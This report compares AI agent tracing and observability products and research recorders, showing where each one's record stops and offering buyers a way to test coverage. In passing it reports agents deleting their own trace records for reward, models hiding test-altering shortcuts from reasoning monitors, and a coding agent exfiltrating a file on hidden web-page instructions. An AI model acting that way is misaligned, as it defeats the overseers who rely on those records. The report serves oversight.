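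Akto, a security vendor, makes broader claims. Krishanu, in *Akto Agent Traces*, advertises "End-to-End AI Agent Observability", and Akto's *Traces* promises visibility into "every AI/LLM session" that users and agentic applications start. Krishanu's article ends with a narrower promise, which covers every "captured" session. What Akto captures depends on which connectors a customer installs, and Akto's *AI Discovery Connectors* describes many. One of them, Endpoint Shield, covers coding agents, desktop apps and local MCP servers, but AI that people use in a browser needs a separate extension. Other connectors copy activity records from hosted services such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

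For agents that companies build themselves, Akto sells a second product, Argus, which collects data through its own connectors, operating system monitoring, or traffic the customer routes through Akto's proxy or gateway. The shop would probably need Endpoint Shield for A, Argus for B and a connector for C's platform. If Akto has no connector for that platform, its "every session" claim doesn't cover C. For the agents it covers, Akto provides a good record from prompt to answer, including model responses, tool calls and file access.

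Metoro's *Monitor AI Agents At the Kernel Layer* promises to track agents' behaviour "end-to-end" and to capture "every request, action, and anomaly". Metoro's software uses eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Its advantage over Weave and Langfuse is that it can record a program that an agent starts even if nobody has added tracing code to that program. The software needs a Kubernetes cluster, though, so it could cover B but not A or C.

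Metoro also acknowledges that it mainly observes network protocols. Its audit log is supposed to include new processes, outbound requests, sudden rises in resource use and model calls, but Metoro does not mention file changes. An agent can do a lot of damage by deleting files, so "every action" is probably an overstatement.

Encryption adds another limit. Battarbee explains in *How Metoro Uses eBPF for Zero-Instrumentation Observability* that Metoro can intercept encrypted traffic, but whether an eBPF recorder can read a program's traffic generally depends on how the program encrypts it. The software company Harness lists the encryption libraries that its eBPF recorder supports, and Metoro's customers should ask for a similar list. Even a recorder that can read both sides of a call may not be able to connect them. According to OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI*, OpenTelemetry's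 tool for tracing programs without changing their code can't add the trace identifier at the network level to encrypted traffic that uses HTTP/2, a common web protocol.

CrowdStrike's evidence comes from two attacks it staged at its September 2026 conference. The company says its sensor caught both thefts. Columbus notes that nobody had manipulated the model in the attack that used a plugin, so a product that checked only prompts would have passed the plugin as clean.

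These demonstrations make it plausible that a recorder on the device can catch effects that don't appear in prompts. But CrowdStrike chose the attacks and ran them itself under controlled conditions, so the results can't tell us how often the sensor would miss one. Blocking a theft is also easier than tracing it, because the sensor can stop credentials from leaving without identifying the request that started the process.

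A recorder on the device also depends on the agent staying there. Asymptote launched Beacon as an endpoint recorder, and in the launch post justindsouza called endpoint records "the foundation for agent security." About two and a half weeks later, in *Agent Visibility Beyond the Endpoint*, justindsouza argued that the record had to follow agents into build pipelines, cloud sandboxes and hosted services, and announced that Beacon would expand to cover them. The two posts don't contradict each other, but the second amounts to an admission by Asymptote that endpoint records are not enough by themselves.

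In July 2026, Anthropic moved the work of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, to its own servers by default, according to Rebholz in *The Agentic Perimeter is Distributed*. A company that recorded Cowork's activity on its laptops in June could have been missing most of it by July without changing anything itself. Rebholz's employer, Evoke Security, has a commercial interest in this point because it sells a rival to the endpoint products, but customers can check where Cowork runs.

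| Product | What it needs | Where the record stops | What it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave | Code in both the agent and the MCP server | Each side of an MCP call | Prompt to answer, inside each program |
| Langfuse | Tracing code, plus code that passes on the identifier | Programs that the developers can't change | Prompt to answer, across the developers' own programs |
| Datadog AI Guard | An instrumented agent | The edge of the application, unless the team adds other logs | Prompt to answer, and part of the way from identity to resources |
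| Akto | A connector for each place where agents run | Anywhere without a connector | Prompt to answer |
| Metoro | A Kubernetes cluster | The edge of the cluster | Prompt to effect on one machine, mainly for network activity |
| CrowdStrike | A sensor on the device | Machines without the sensor | Prompt to effect on one device, in two staged attacks |

None of the six products traces an instruction to every later effect. Probably no product could, because effects can spread through systems that nobody involved knows about. When one of Anthropic's models published a software package during a test, the package ran on 15 real systems that the model had not chosen. A complete trace would have needed records from all 15.

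### What researchers have measured

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built and tested a Linux system that links an agent's prompts to events on the machine without changing the agent. One eBPF program copies the text of model calls at the encryption library, before outgoing text is encrypted and after incoming text is decrypted. Another records when the agent, or any process descended from it, starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection.

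To decide which model response led to which event, AgentSight checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether the two share text, such as a filename. A second model then searches the combined record for signs of trouble.

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases:

- A coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent out a system file. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model judged that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.
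- A research agent kept repeating a web search that had already failed. The second model identified the loop and its cause.
- Six coding agents worked on one project, and the record showed that they delayed one another by competing for locked files.

AgentSight slowed three ordinary coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9% (2.9% on average), with only three runs of each. These cases show that the method can produce a useful record with little slowdown. But Zheng and colleagues did not report how many of AgentSight's links were correct, the figure an investigator would most want.

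Timing and process ancestry are both unreliable for linking a delayed effect to the agent that caused it. Suppose an agent creates a scheduled job and exits, and the operating system runs the job an hour later. The new process does not descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by attaching a label to each exchange with a model and passing the label on to any file the agent writes. A process that later opens the file inherits the label, even in a different session.

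AgentLoupe traced two staged attacks of this kind back to the exchange that caused them, and slowed ordinary tasks by at most 8%. Labels could spread too far, since many harmless programs could open a labelled file. Bao and colleagues have rules to limit this but have not yet measured how often a label is wrong or missing. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, which seems right, but they did not run the two systems side by side on these attacks.

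Wong and Chen built a recorder that works on several operating systems, but that flexibility can mean missed processes and slower workloads. The recorder checks the list of running processes at intervals instead of recording each event as it happens. In a test with 30 processes that each lasted about 16 milliseconds, it caught 18 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none when it checked every 500. It also made three test workloads take between 62% and 409% longer. These workloads started many processes and wrote many files, so the slowdown would probably be smaller for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

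A missed process can also produce a false link. Wong and Chen's software links a tool call to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. In their tests, even this cautious rule linked calls to the wrong process when the real one had not been recorded but a similar one had. A company that relied on such a link might blame one agent for what another had done.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured how complete these records are on a test system that kept its own ledger of every action. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions. Three other records covered what they did: the programs' own spans, the access logs of the services they called, and the final state of the system, including its outgoing messages. In the main experiment, each run lasted about two minutes, and for 15 to 45 seconds of it Theodoro shut down the software that forwards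 the spans and access logs.

The spans missed 19% of actions on average and the access logs missed 30%. In the 277 runs that passed the study's checks, 6.8% of actions were in none of the three records, and even combined, the records were complete in only two runs. Theodoro deliberately caused outages in these runs, so the figures do not show how often real products lose data. In 58 runs without an outage, nothing was missing. Theodoro works on a commercial AI gateway but used nothing from it in the study.

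A log can also be intact and still leave out most actions. In another of Theodoro's experiments, an agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through a tool that could run many operations from one script. The logs recorded only one call for each script, so an investigator would have had to read the scripts to find out what the agent had done.

Krishanu recommends that auditors check the trace after a security rule blocks an agent's action, to see whether the agent stopped, asked for help or tried another route. Incomplete records are a particular problem for this check. An auditor can probably rely on a trace that shows a second attempt, but if the trace shows none, either the agent didn't try again or the product failed to record it. Theodoro also cites research in which agents deleted their own trace records, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward.

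### Whether a trace shows why an agent acted

Akto also claims that its traces help teams understand why something happened. Krishanu's examples include why an agent chose a tool and whether conflicting instructions changed its behaviour. This is harder to support than a claim about what the agent did, but part of it is reasonable. If a trace includes the full text the model received, an investigator can see everything that might have influenced it. A complete record could also rule out an explanation, because a hostile instruction that never reached the model can't have changed its output.

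Traces often leave out the text needed to find the step that introduced a fault. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) presents 312 artificial traces of agents updating a record, such as an order. In 216 of them, an early step picked a reference to the wrong record, and later steps updated that record without any error until a final check failed. Five AI models read the traces and tried to detect the faults and find the steps that introduced them.

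With full traces, the models identified the step responsible for a fault between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to a basic set of fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models still detected nearly every fault, scoring at least 99.5% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, but they identified the responsible step at most 0.5% of the time.

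The test's design partly explains this result, because the shortened traces left out the reference that had gone wrong. Developers can also choose to include much more text in real OpenTelemetry traces. The result is still a useful warning, since Claude Code's spans omit the user's prompt and the details of tool calls by default. A team could have a trace of every step and see that a task failed, but not where it went wrong.

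Zhu and Pu also tested pairs of traces that looked identical but had different origins, so the only right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Even when told to check the evidence first, two of the five models named a single origin every time. Buyers should be careful with products that use a model to explain a trace, because the explanation may be a guess.

Even a full record of an agent's text may not show why it acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some traces include it. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes, and penalises it in training whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would wrongly think it had improved. A tracing product could store all of that reasoning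 without capturing any sign of the shortcuts.

An experiment would give investigators better evidence of the cause. If they suspect that a sentence in a support ticket led A to edit the wrong file, they can rerun the task in a test environment several times with the sentence and several times without it. If A edits the wrong file in nine out of ten runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence is very probably the cause. A good trace makes this experiment possible because it records the context they have to recreate.

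### The case for combining records

Vendors can reasonably answer much of this by saying that no single recorder has to cover everything. Akto's connectors all feed one inventory. Beacon collects activity from more than 12 agent products and can forward it to security software from other companies, including CrowdStrike and Datadog. MCP also now has a standard place for the trace identifier, which tools such as Langfuse can use to join an agent's trace to a server's.

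The companies that host agents are also releasing more data. According to Rebholz, Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 with no way for customers to monitor it and added incomplete OpenTelemetry support in April. In August, it made Cowork's records and some of Claude Code's available through the same interface as its other compliance data. Rebholz expects visibility into agents to be much simpler within a year, a guess that these changes make plausible.

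Theodoro's figures show that combining records works much better when they are of different kinds. If the spans and the access logs had failed independently, about 6% of actions (0.19 × 0.30) would have been missing from both. In fact, about 17% were, barely better than with the spans alone, because the same outages hit both. Adding the final state of the system reduced the share to 6.8%. The final state has different gaps, since it doesn't show changes that the agent later undid.

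A company with three monitoring products may therefore have less protection than it thinks if all three send their data through the same collector. It would probably gain more from a record kept by the system the agent changes, such as the code repository's history or the payment system's list of refunds.

Combining records also creates more chances to link them wrongly, and it can't produce records that an outside company refuses to share. For agents such as A and B, the shop could probably trace most of the path from an identity to the resources it accessed, as long as each agent has its own identity and the shop controls the services involved. It would still depend on C's platform and the delivery company for records of anything that happened on their servers.

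### A test for buyers

Buyers can measure a product's coverage. They would first ask the vendor where its tracing starts and ends, and write down the answer. Then they would have their agents carry out a set of known actions and compare the product's record with what happened. Evidence of each action has to come from outside the product, such as the changed file or the email that arrived.

Suppose the shop tests 40 actions. The product records 31 of them (78%) and correctly links 26 to the request that started them (65%):

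| Where the action took place | Actions | Recorded | Linked to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's container on the laptop | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| A's cloud session | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B's service and the payment server | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| The outside ticket system | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C's platform | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 31 (78%) | 26 (65%) |

The vendor could describe these results more favourably without lying. It could divide 26 by the 31 recorded actions and claim to have linked 84%. It could also test only A's container and B's service, where the product recorded every action and linked 91%. Of the other 18 actions, the product recorded half and linked a third. The shop should therefore choose the test actions itself and include the places where it expects trouble.

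The shop needs another source of records, probably A's vendor or C's platform, for the nine actions that the product did not record. The five actions that the product recorded but did not link probably need the trace identifier, which B's developers could add to a ticket themselves.

Some of the 40 actions should be hard to trace. They could include a script that makes several changes in one tool call, a job that a sub-agent starts, and a scheduled task that runs after the session has ended. The shop should also restart the product's collector partway through to see what it loses. An engineer should make a few similar changes by hand while A is running. If the product attributes two of those to A, it has made two false links, which the 65% would not reflect.

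Even if the 40 actions were a random sample of the agents' work, the true linking rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. A rival product that linked 29 of the 40 would not be clearly better, although the shop could compare the two products action by action if both recorded the same test. The shop should repeat the test when an agent's vendor changes where the agent runs, as Anthropic did with Cowork.
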